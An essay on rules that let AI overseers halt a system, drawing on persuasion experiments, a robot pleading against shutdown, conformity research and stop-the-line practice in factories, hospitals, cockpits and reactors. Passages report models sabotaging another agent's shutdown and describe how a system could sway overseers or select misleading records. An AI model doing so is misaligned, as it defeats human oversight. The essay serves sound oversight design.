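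Changing what people do may require different arguments from changing what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured whether 14,779 British adults signed a real petition with their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature.

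The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Similarly, an AI system's explanation might get a yes vote from an overseer who already leans towards running the system, without making that overseer more confident that the system is safe. Asking overseers whether the explanation changed their minds could therefore miss much of its effect on the vote.

In the petition and donation experiments, the AI system had to get people to act, as it would under affirmative consent. Neither experiment measured how easily a system could get people to do nothing, which is all it would have to do under a standing objection.

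### How long persuasion lasts

If persuasion wore off quickly, a company could protect itself by delaying the vote. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the conversations about donating no longer had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

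A pause of an hour or a week is therefore unlikely to remove the effect, and a pause of several months would be expensive if the system is safe. A pause also achieves little if the system can repeat its arguments the day before the vote.

But repetition doesn't always favour the persuader. Liu and colleagues found that Claude began the ten-question quiz about 13 percentage points more persuasive than human persuaders, but lost about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, the share of its later advice they followed fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with human persuaders made no significant difference.

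People who catch an AI system misleading them become harder to persuade. A company could use this by telling the whole committee whenever anyone finds a false statement in the system's explanations. This would not help against a system that was honest for months and then lied about one serious incident.

### Machines that ask to stay on

A machine may also appeal to people's feelings. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

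Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Among those who tried to switch it off, people who had heard the plea waited 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who had not.

The 13 people are 30% of those who heard the plea, but this figure doesn't show how often people would fail to shut down a system when they should. The robot was harmless, nobody had given the participants a reason to switch it off, and the instruction left the choice to them. Some of the 13 felt sorry for the robot or wanted to respect its wishes. Others said they left it on because they had a free choice, were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong.

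A friendly conversation beforehand had no significant effect on whether people switched the robot off. People delayed longest, 14 seconds on average, when the robot had behaved like a machine before making its emotional plea. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea conflicted with people's earlier impression of the robot. A system that had never shown emotion could therefore still make its overseers hesitate.

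People with strongly negative attitudes towards robots did not wait significantly longer after the plea. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) cites a similar finding from a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, in which people who liked robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. If any one overseer can shut a system down, a company could benefit from including one who dislikes such systems, though that overseer might also cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

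Even without a plea, people can find it unpleasant to switch a machine off. Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to turn off an industrial robot arm that had seemed to watch them sort screws. When all its motors stopped at once, most students described the arm as if it had died, but when it first folded slowly inwards, most said it had gone to sleep. Overseers might find it easier to pause a system than to shut it down for good, although the experiment did not test whether the slow folding made people more willing to turn the arm off.

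The participants in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* were closer to an overseer's position, because they themselves asked to stop their task, a visual search. A coach then urged them several times to keep practising. They went along with robot coaches for up to 11 minutes, though less than with a human coach. The result was the same in a second group, from a culture with a strict chain of command.

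Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a language model that can argue against being switched off. Nao's lines were scripted, and a hidden experimenter chose when it said them. A modern system could respond to an overseer's actual reasons for stopping it, so Nao's 13 out of 43 may be a poor estimate of how often it would succeed.

### Whether several people err together

No published experiment appears to have compared stopping rules while an AI system tried to persuade the people voting. The persuasion studies had one person in each conversation, and the mock-jury experiments had groups but no persuader. Researchers therefore have to infer whether five overseers would fall for the same argument.

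The persuasion studies suggest that choosing overseers from different backgrounds may offer less protection than a company expects. In the 2025 experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to their effect, so a persuader hardly needs a different case for each overseer. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as demographics, politics and psychology. In 45 of them, AI systems were significantly more persuasive than people.

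An argument that works equally well on everyone raises each overseer's *m*, but it doesn't necessarily make them all fail on the same occasion. They will tend to fail together if some dangers are easier to explain away than others. Suppose each overseer misses half of the dangers that are easy to explain away and a tenth of the rest, and the two kinds are equally common. Each overseer still misses 30% on average, but 1.6% of dangers get past all five, more than six times the 0.24% that would if the miss rate were 30% for every danger. Topics did differ in the experiments, where the AI systems' lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 points on one policy issue to 9.6 on another.

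Studies of automation show that adding a second person can do little to prevent errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The automated aids sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave advice that other instruments contradicted. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss the unreported problems and to follow the bad advice. After training about overreliance on automation, people followed bad advice less often but did not miss fewer problems.

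Those participants were students, but *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) found the same pattern among professional pilots. Crews again did no better than pilots flying alone, and neither training nor reminders to check the automation helped. On an oversight committee, then, a second overseer who watches the same dashboard may add almost nothing. The automation in these studies wasn't designed to mislead anyone, so the errors came from shared reliance on it.

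Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose, and the second check can catch errors that a single check misses. In a randomised trial, Douglass and colleagues (2018) asked pairs of nurses to treat a simulated patient and planted two errors. Nurses who used a single check noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, and those who used a double check noticed it every time. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%. The trial had only 43 pairs, so these figures are imprecise.

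Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses on the wards of a children's hospital giving more than 3,500 doses that required a double check, and only about 1% of the doses were checked independently. In more than nine cases out of ten, the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. They found no significant link between double checking and fewer errors when the check was compulsory.

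These studies and the Dutch mammogram results, in which a second radiologist reduced missed cancers from 29% to 19%, suggest that a second overseer's value depends mostly on whether that person examines the evidence. A second radiologist looks at the images again, but a nurse who has just heard the answer may only confirm it. To benefit from five vetoes, a company would need at least some overseers to examine the logs themselves before reading the system's explanation or hearing a colleague's opinion.

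### What one ally does

Overseers who discuss a decision can also influence one another. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked students in groups to say which of three lines matched another in length. All but one member of each group worked for the experimenter and sometimes gave the same wrong answer aloud. People judging alone almost never made a mistake, but those who heard the rest of the group agree on a wrong answer went along with it about 37% of the time.

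When one other person in the group dissented by giving the right answer, people yielded only about a quarter as often. Even when the dissenter was further from the truth than the majority, the error rate still fell to 9%. In some sessions the dissenter joined the majority partway through, and people then yielded about as often as if they had never had support.

Asch's results suggest that an AI system can gain from persuading four overseers even if it cannot persuade the fifth. Suppose again that all five want to stop the system and that it has a 48% chance of winning over each one. If they vote without talking, the chance that nobody objects is 2.5%. Now suppose they speak in turn before voting. A single remaining doubter gives in 37% of the time, as in Asch's groups, and each of two remaining doubters gives in 9% of the time. Three or more doubters hold firm. The chance that nobody objects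 rises to about 8%.

This calculation is only a rough guide. Asch's students could see the right answer, while an overseer who doubts a complicated explanation has less reason to feel sure and may yield more readily. But an overseer has a formal duty to object, which Asch's students did not have.

Asch also found that people yielded much less when they wrote their answers privately. An overseer who has recorded an objection before the meeting has to withdraw it to go along with the group, and the others can see that someone has objected. Afterwards, the five can still compare what the system told each of them. An early objection also helps other doubters, even if their worries are different.

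An ally helps most under rules that require several objections, because a lone doubter who has to persuade two colleagues may see little point in trying. A doubter who holds a veto needs only the confidence to use it.

### AI systems as overseers

A company might make some of the five overseers AI systems, which can read far more of the logs than a person can. Their independence is doubtful because earlier work on panels of AI systems found that language models often make the same mistakes. These overseers may also interfere with the shutdown of another AI system.

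In September 2026, Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff published *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of 17 models. Financial Express reported that models interfered with another AI agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. They interfered more often when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. Telling them not to interfere reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The experiments took place in controlled settings and don't show that current systems would resist a real shutdown.

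According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade-press account, models interfered less with shutdown when the other agent was a stranger, and much less when their surroundings presented shutdown as routine. A company that wants AI overseers should therefore avoid choosing them from agents that work with the system they oversee, and could make brief, reversible halts a normal part of its operation.

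The study measured interference with a shutdown and did not measure votes on whether to order one. In a hypothetical worst case, two of the five overseers are AI systems that never object, and each of the three people independently misses 30% of dangerous systems. Under the any-one-stops rule, a dangerous system keeps running only if all three people miss it, which happens 2.7% of the time. Under the majority-stops rule, all three people must object, so a dangerous system keeps running 66% of the time. Under the all-must-stop rule, it always keeps running because the two AI overseers never object.

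An AI overseer that never objects therefore does the least harm under a rule that lets any single overseer shut the system down, because it cannot cancel a person's objection. It can still do harm if the human overseers start to rely on it. The flight crews missed problems that their automated aids had failed to report, and human overseers could similarly mistake an AI overseer's silence for a sign that it had checked.

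## Factories, hospitals and cockpits where one person may stop the work

Car makers, hospitals, oil companies and airlines have long let individual workers stop work that looks faulty or unsafe. Many of these workers had managers, customers or colleagues who wanted the work to go on, though none had to resist an AI system. Their experience gives some idea of how often people use a right to stop work, and of what discourages them from using it.

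### What happens when a worker pulls the andon cord

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line may pull the andon cord, which runs the length of the line. The line usually keeps moving when someone does. Toyota explained in a 1992 booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), that the pull lights a numbered lamp to call a supervisor to the right workstation, and that the line stops only at the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job.

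Jeffrey Liker and David Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook* puts the delay between a worker pulling the cord and the line stopping at 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). If the team leader helps fix the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, the line stops at a fixed position, where everyone is between tasks. An immediate stop could catch workers halfway through a job and cause new defects.

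In the layout Liker and Meier describe, only one segment of the line stops. Small stocks of unfinished cars between segments, enough for no more than about ten minutes of production in total, keep the rest supplied. Toyota UK explains that another pull restarts the line once the problem is solved. Workers then need a little time to get back in sync, like cars moving off one by one at a green light.

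At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, each worker pulled the cord nearly twelve times a shift on average, and about one of those pulls stopped the line, according to Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992).

Other counts from Georgetown differ. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* cites about 5,000 pulls a day, a figure from Toyota's virtual tour of the plant, which was then building 2,000 vehicles a day. A 2007 BBC story, retold by Lean Blog, put the number at about 2,000 a week. The two counts may cover different years or parts of the plant, and neither separates the pulls that stopped the line from those that didn't.

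### Why a false alarm costs so little

Most cord pulls at Toyota take up a team leader's time but don't stop production, so workers can pull the cord when they only suspect a problem. If each of 5,000 daily pulls stopped a line for ten seconds, the stops would total nearly 14 hours a day, but if only one pull in twelve does, the total is about 70 minutes, spread over many segments.

People who want an andon cord for AI sometimes overlook the delay between pulling the cord and the line stopping. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write that any Toyota worker can stop the whole factory, and they want similar protection for people who object to decisions about advanced AI. A company that followed that description would adopt a far more expensive rule than Toyota's. The table shows how the company with five overseers might instead adapt Toyota's actual procedure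 to the AI system that manages its network.

| On the assembly line | For the AI system |
|---|---|
| A pull calls the team leader | An objection calls a named person who must respond within minutes |
| The line runs on to the end of the job | The system finishes or reverses the change it is making |
| One segment stops | The system can no longer change anything, but keeps monitoring |
| Small stocks keep other segments supplied | Staff handle urgent requests, and the rest wait in a queue |
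| The line halts unless someone fixes the problem | The system shuts down unless someone finds a harmless cause |

If the system's work is worth $10,000 a day, a ten-minute partial stop would cost at most about $70. With the error rates used earlier for independent overseers, a lone objection would then be worth acting on if a missed shutdown would cost more than about $226,000, compared with the earlier figure of $1.4 million for a one-hour halt.

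Timing is more difficult. A car with a loose part moves along the line at a known speed, so another 30 seconds does little harm, but an AI system could delete a company's backups in that time. Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that a stop command arriving seconds late may come after the harm. The company should therefore block new changes at once and use the delay only to decide whether to shut the system down completely. Even then, Perez points out, tasks the system has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent may still take effect.

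The company must also decide who can cancel an objection. Suppose a sixth person responds to every objection, can cancel any of them alone, and has the same error rates as the five overseers. False shutdowns fall from 9.6% of reviews to 0.2%, but missed shutdowns rise from 0.24% to 30%, because a system that persuades the sixth person doesn't have to persuade anyone else. To keep the protection of five vetoes, the company would have to let each objection stand until the overseer who raised it withdraws it.

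Toyota's own managers have sometimes cancelled stops too readily. *Teams at NUMMI* (Adler, 1996) draws on field research from 1989 to 1994 at a California car plant that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. Workers there valued the right to stop the line because it showed that managers would give up production for quality. But when the plant was behind schedule, group leaders sometimes cancelled a stop by immediately pulling the cord again, and left the underlying problem for later.

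### The same cord in other factories

Around the time Georgetown's workers were pulling the cord 2,000 times a week, workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker told Lean Blog that Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and had appointed team leaders to answer the calls. Then Ford's finance department told the plant that it would be compared with a sister plant that had no such leaders, and that the job might be abolished if it didn't prove its value. Liker thinks the old culture prevailed as a result, though he admits he can't prove the approach would have worked with more time.

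A journalist made this comparison, and the Ford and Toyota plants differed in age, products and management. Still, Ford probably did not have a thousand times fewer problems than Toyota. For an oversight committee, a long period without objections may show only that people have stopped objecting.

Slow responses can have the same effect. In *Will a real andon system bring the factory to a full stop?*, Ballé (2017) reports that in most companies he has seen install a cord, requests soon overwhelm local managers, responses slow down, and workers give up pulling it.

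Ballé also describes an electronics company that avoided this. Its machines stopped only after making about ten faulty components in a row, and maintenance staff said that stopping at every fault would bring the plant to a standstill. The director reprogrammed just three machines to stop at every fault and had the whole maintenance team work only on those for a week. Once those three could run normally, the team moved on to the next three. Quality and running time eventually improved across the plant. A company could introduce the any-one-stops rule in the same way, applying it first to one part of an AI system's work and removing the causes of false alarms there before extending it to the rest.

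### "Stop the line" in a hospital

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle adapted Toyota's method to patient care in 2002. According to Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms*, the hospital requires anyone who sees a danger to a patient to halt the activity and report it. In Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, Cathie Furman, the executive in charge of quality, recalled the worry that "we would never get the line started again". Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, asked his senior executives to drop what they were doing and answer the calls themselves, to show staff that the hospital was serious.

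The hospital's reporting system received its 50,000th alert in September 2014, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. By the end of that year, staff were sending an average of 879 alerts a month, up from roughly 350 a month over the programme's first twelve years but short of the 1,000 that managers wanted.

These figures show that people will report many problems when somebody senior responds. They don't measure how often anyone stopped treatment, because staff also used the system to report harm that had already happened. A rising count also doesn't mean that care was getting more dangerous. The managers' target makes sense only if many dangers had previously gone unreported.

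Other hospitals have given staff the right to stop the work without making sure that someone responds right away. Lean Blog describes "stop the line" schemes in which a worried nurse or doctor has to email an inbox or call a phone line that sometimes goes to voicemail.

### Oil rigs, refineries and building sites

Oil companies call the same right stop-work authority. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it on 20 April 2010, when the crew tested whether cement had sealed a well in the Gulf of Mexico. Pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero but rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. A member of the drilling crew attributed the reading to a "bladder effect". A second test, on a different pipe, showed no pressure, and BP's representatives on the rig accepted the explanation. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

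Industry experts later told the presidential commission on the disaster that there was no such effect. Federal investigators concluded that the crew's failure to stop work, despite repeated warnings, had contributed to the blowout. The five overseers with unauthorised changes in their logs are in a similar situation. Somebody confidently explained an alarming reading, and nobody used their right to stop the work. As far as investigators could tell, the man who offered the explanation believed it, so the shared error did not depend on deception.

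US regulators now require offshore operators to let all personnel stop dangerous work without fear of reprisal. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one, as Perez explains. Chevron already had a stop-work policy at the time of the fire, but its unit kept running for more than two hours after workers found a leaking pipe, until the pipe ruptured.

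The California rule accounts for the danger that stopping a refinery can pose. But it also lets the operator reject a worker's recommendation to shut down a unit, so anyone who wants the unit to keep running needs to persuade only the operator.

Workers elsewhere in the United States may have only the right to refuse their own task. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting employees who refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and both received written reprimands.

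Many construction firms also promise their workers stop-work authority, but figures on its use are scarce. Even a full count of stops would leave out the times when someone saw a danger and kept quiet. Aviation has better data on that, because airlines record how each approach was flown.

### Pilots who land anyway

In a go-around, a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Airlines require an aircraft to have the right speed, rate of descent and flap setting, among other conditions, by a certain height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If it doesn't, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around. At most airlines either pilot may call for a go-around, and the other is expected to comply.

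Either pilot has the right to break off a landing and go around, but crews rarely do so when an approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, estimates from airlines' monitoring of their flights that about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

The project also surveyed pilots about unstable approaches they had flown. Many thought the official conditions were unrealistically strict, and managers at their airlines often did little when crews ignored them. Pilots also learn from experience that nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing. A crew that continues usually lands on time and sees no harm done, while a crew that goes around uses extra fuel, arrives late and never finds out whether the landing would have been safe.

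Going around can also be dangerous. The foundation found that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome, such as running low on fuel or exceeding the aircraft's limits. The true share is probably lower, because these are only the cases that somebody chose to report. Still, pilots are weighing real drawbacks against a small risk in landing, and some of the 97% may have judged correctly.

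Rank can make it harder for the junior pilot to speak up. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge an error. The captain was flying in more than four-fifths of the accidents, so the person who needed to object was the captain's subordinate. The review did not cover safe flights, so it can't show how much more often such failures happen before accidents.

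According to Perez, the industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. An oversight committee could likewise agree in advance which logged events must pause an AI system, so that no overseer has to decide under pressure whether an event is serious enough. The pilots' record suggests that such a list will work only if someone follows up when overseers disregard it.

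### The stop button nobody pressed

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old man from Boston, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The moving steps caught his shirt and pulled it tight around his throat. Perez reports that security video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes, although a marked stop button was beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

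Cambridge Day counted more than a dozen riders who went by. About 18 minutes passed before one of them called emergency services, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Two riders had briefly pulled at McCluskey before moving on, so at least some people were willing to help but didn't think of the button or didn't know about it.

One likely cause is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where people feel less need to act when others could act instead. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in separate rooms talk over an intercom, then played a recording in which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. The table shows how many students reported the seizure before it ended. Its last column shows how often nobody would act if several people each behaved like these students.

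| People who could help | Share who reported the seizure in time | Chance that nobody would |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 15% |
| Two | 62% | 14% |
| Five | 31% | 16% |

Five people gave no more protection than one, because each was much less likely to act. The students in the experiment could not see one another, and people in public places often do better. Perez cites research on security footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. The table is still a reason for caution about the standing objection, because if each of five overseers assumes that a colleague is checking the logs, four of the vetoes may add no protection.

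After McCluskey's death became widely known, the transit authority began broadcasting announcements about the stop buttons. When clothing caught in the same escalator again in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The person ahead of the trapped rider pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and the rider escaped with a hand injury. The publicity may have helped, but one case is not enough to establish that.

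Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. A company that worries about false shutdowns of its AI system may likewise be tempted not to publicize how overseers can object.

### How Challenger's engineers lost the argument

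Before a rocket launch, controllers ask every station in turn whether it is "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues write of this poll, "Nobody has to win the argument." The poll is a form of affirmative consent, and it also reduces the diffusion of responsibility, since each station has to answer for itself and can't leave the objection to others.

The space shuttle Challenger launched under such a system on 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that engineers had argued the evening before against launching.

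The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. They feared that the rubber rings sealing each booster's joints would be too stiff to work in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended not launching unless the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature on the coldest launch so far.

NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. This gave Thiokol a veto, so NASA could launch on time only if the company withdrew its objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He also pointed out that hot gas had leaked past the seals on a warm launch, at 75°F, as well as on the cold one, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter.

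This argument was persuasive because it considered only flights with damaged seals. When the commission later added the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The evidence for the engineers' view was available that night, but nobody on the call put it together. An AI system that chose which records to show its overseers could deliberately create the same impression.

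Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then said a management decision was needed and polled only the four managers. Robert Lund, the head of engineering, had supported his engineers until then. Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his vote.

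When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials who gave the final approval never learned of the engineers' objection, so it could not come up in the launch poll the next morning.

The rule that any one person can stop the work failed here because the most worried engineers had no vote, and the company that did have one gave it up under pressure. Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove that it was safe. Reversing the burden of proof this way can turn a rule that requires consent to proceed into one that requires someone to keep objecting to stop the work, even if the written rule stays the same.

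Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, was separately worried about ice on the launch pad. On the morning of the launch, its managers told NASA that they could not assure a safe flight. NASA did not treat this as a "no-go", and the commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous. Under affirmative consent, an ambiguous answer should count as an objection.

At a company with an AI system, it is most important that the people who understand the logs can each shut the system down themselves. If a manager holds the veto on behalf of five engineers, anyone who wants to keep the system running only has to persuade the manager, even if all five engineers object.

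### Protecting the person who objects

When someone stops the work, everyone can see the disruption, such as a late flight or an idle production line, but often nobody can prove that stopping prevented an accident. People who stop the work therefore risk blame even when their judgement is good.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. After McDonald told the commission what had happened, Thiokol moved him to a lesser job. It restored him and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters only after members of Congress protested, and few objectors can count on that kind of help.

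Workplaces have tried several ways of reducing the risk to the person who stops the work. At Toyota, a team leader who answers a call is supposed to help with the problem and not scold the worker who raised it. Virginia Mason made stopping a duty, so a nurse can tell an angry surgeon that the rules left no choice. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose disclosing objectors' names only to an independent supervisor, while publishing the name of anyone who overrides a serious warning. That would shift some of the blame from objectors to those who override them.

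Confidentiality would be hard to keep on a committee of five, where colleagues can often guess who objected. Confidentiality also makes it harder for overseers to compare what the AI system has told each of them. A duty to object in defined circumstances avoids both problems, but it can't cover dangers that nobody foresaw.

No one appears to have tested these protections separately, so the evidence for them comes mostly from organisations that changed many things at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". A company can at least test whether its own overseers would object by occasionally planting a warning in the logs, with a plausible explanation attached, and counting how many overseers try to stop the system.

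## The cost of false and abusive stops in reactors, railways and the Polish parliament

People in cockpits and on drilling rigs often failed to use their right to stop. Reactors, railways and the old Polish parliament had the opposite problem, because a single sensor, passenger or deputy could stop everything without good reason. In response, reactor engineers required two sensors to agree, railways let drivers delay the stop, and Poland abolished its veto.

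### How sensors vote

Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have sensors that shut them down automatically when a reading, such as pressure, passes a set limit. Engineers call this a trip. In a one-out-of-two scheme, either of two sensors can trip the plant, which is an any-one-stops rule for machines. Two-out-of-three and two-out-of-four schemes need at least two sensors to signal danger.

A faulty sensor may stay silent in an emergency, or it may signal danger when nothing is wrong and cause a false, or "spurious", trip. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, sets out the usual approximations for both failures. Let λ be the number of times a year that a sensor develops a hidden fault that would keep it silent, *T* the time in years between tests, σ the number of false signals a sensor gives each year, and *D* the time in years that a repair takes. If sensors fail independently,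 the formulas are:

| Scheme | Chance of failing in an emergency | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λ*T*/2 | σ |
| One-out-of-two | (λ*T*)²/3 | 2σ |
| Two-out-of-three | (λ*T*)² | 6σ²*D* |
| Two-out-of-four | (λ*T*)³ | 12σ²*D* |

A two-out-of-three scheme trips falsely only if one of the three sensors gives a false signal and one of the other two does the same before staff have repaired the first. If each sensor gives false signals at a rate σ and takes time *D* to repair, the first event has a rate of 3σ and the second has a probability of 2σ*D*, so the rate of false trips is 6σ²*D*.

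Real sensors can also fail together because they share a design flaw, a power supply or a careless technician. Engineers account for these common-cause failures with a beta factor, β, the share of failures that affect every sensor at once. They replace λ with (1 − β)λ in the formulas for several sensors and add βλ*T*/2 to the chance of failing in an emergency. For schemes that need two signals, they also replace σ with (1 − β)σ and add βσ to the rate of false trips.

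Suppose each sensor develops a hidden fault once every 50 years and gives a false signal once every 10 years. Staff test each sensor once a year, and a repair takes three days.

| Scheme | Fails in an emergency, β = 0 | Fails in an emergency, β = 10% | False trip, β = 0 | False trip, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 900 | Every 5 years | Every 5 years |
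| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 760 | Every 2,000 years | Every 96 years |
| Two-out-of-four | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 990 | Every 1,000 years | Every 93 years |

If sensors fail independently, replacing one-out-of-two voting with two-out-of-three makes a missed emergency three times as likely. If 10% of failures affect every sensor at once (a beta factor of 10%), the switch makes a missed emergency only about 20% more likely, and false trips still become 19 times rarer. Requiring a second signal then gives up little protection, because most of the remaining danger comes from these shared failures.

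The same reasoning would favour requiring two overseers to object if every persuasive argument worked on all of them or on none. But an argument may persuade all but one, and under that rule the remaining overseer could not stop the system alone.

### When every safeguard has the same fault

In February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically although its sensors had detected a problem. Either of its two circuit breakers could have shut it down by opening, but both stuck. An operator shut it down by hand about half a minute later. According to the US regulator, the NRC, a failure to shut down can rupture a reactor's cooling system. Adding more breakers of the same kind might not have helped at Salem, but the operator had a different way of opening the existing ones.

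The beta factor depends heavily on design. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a method that scores a nuclear control system in eight categories, such as how well its channels are separated. The worst score in every category gives a beta factor of 30%, and the best score in every category gives 0.1%. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) instead bases its beta factors for the petroleum industry on operating experience. A company that plants test warnings in its AI system's logs could similarly estimate a beta factor for its overseers by counting how often several of them miss the same warning.

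False alarms need to be estimated separately from missed dangers, because a fault that causes one may not cause the other. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a stuck part that prevents a valve from closing in an emergency but can't make it close at the wrong time. Similarly, an AI system's argument for staying on may lead all five overseers to miss a danger without making them raise false alarms together.

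### What a false trip costs

American reactors once tripped often. *1983 Reactor Trip Statistics* (Eisenhut, 1984) lists 499 unplanned trips at 77 plants, or 6.5 per plant. One plant tripped 21 times. Equipment faults alone caused 40% of the trips, and 18% of those were spurious. Staff activities such as testing and maintenance contributed to another 47%, of which 27% were spurious. The two groups together include about 100 spurious trips, a fifth of the total. In most of the other trips, a reading had passed its limit.

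*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) lists only 41 events for 2022, when the country had just over 90 reactors. Of the 41 events, 34 were in a category that includes spurious trips and several other kinds. The two reports count events differently, but trips have clearly become much rarer. Experience probably explains some of the fall, since plants in their first two years of operation averaged 14.5 trips each in 1983. A company should also expect more false shutdowns when an AI system is new, and shouldn't judge its stopping rule by the first few months alone.

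*Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst et al., 2012) reports that a trip takes a reactor out of service for about two days. It examined 96 trips from 2007 to mid-2012 that better design might have prevented, and found that the protection system had caused 16 of them, mostly during maintenance or testing. In five of the 16, part of the system had already tripped without anyone noticing, and when staff tested another part, the test supplied the second signal needed to shut the reactor down.

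If a rule requires two objections to halt the system, an objection made months ago and never resolved or withdrawn would let the next overseer to object halt it alone. The committee should therefore display every open objection and decide in advance when each one lapses.

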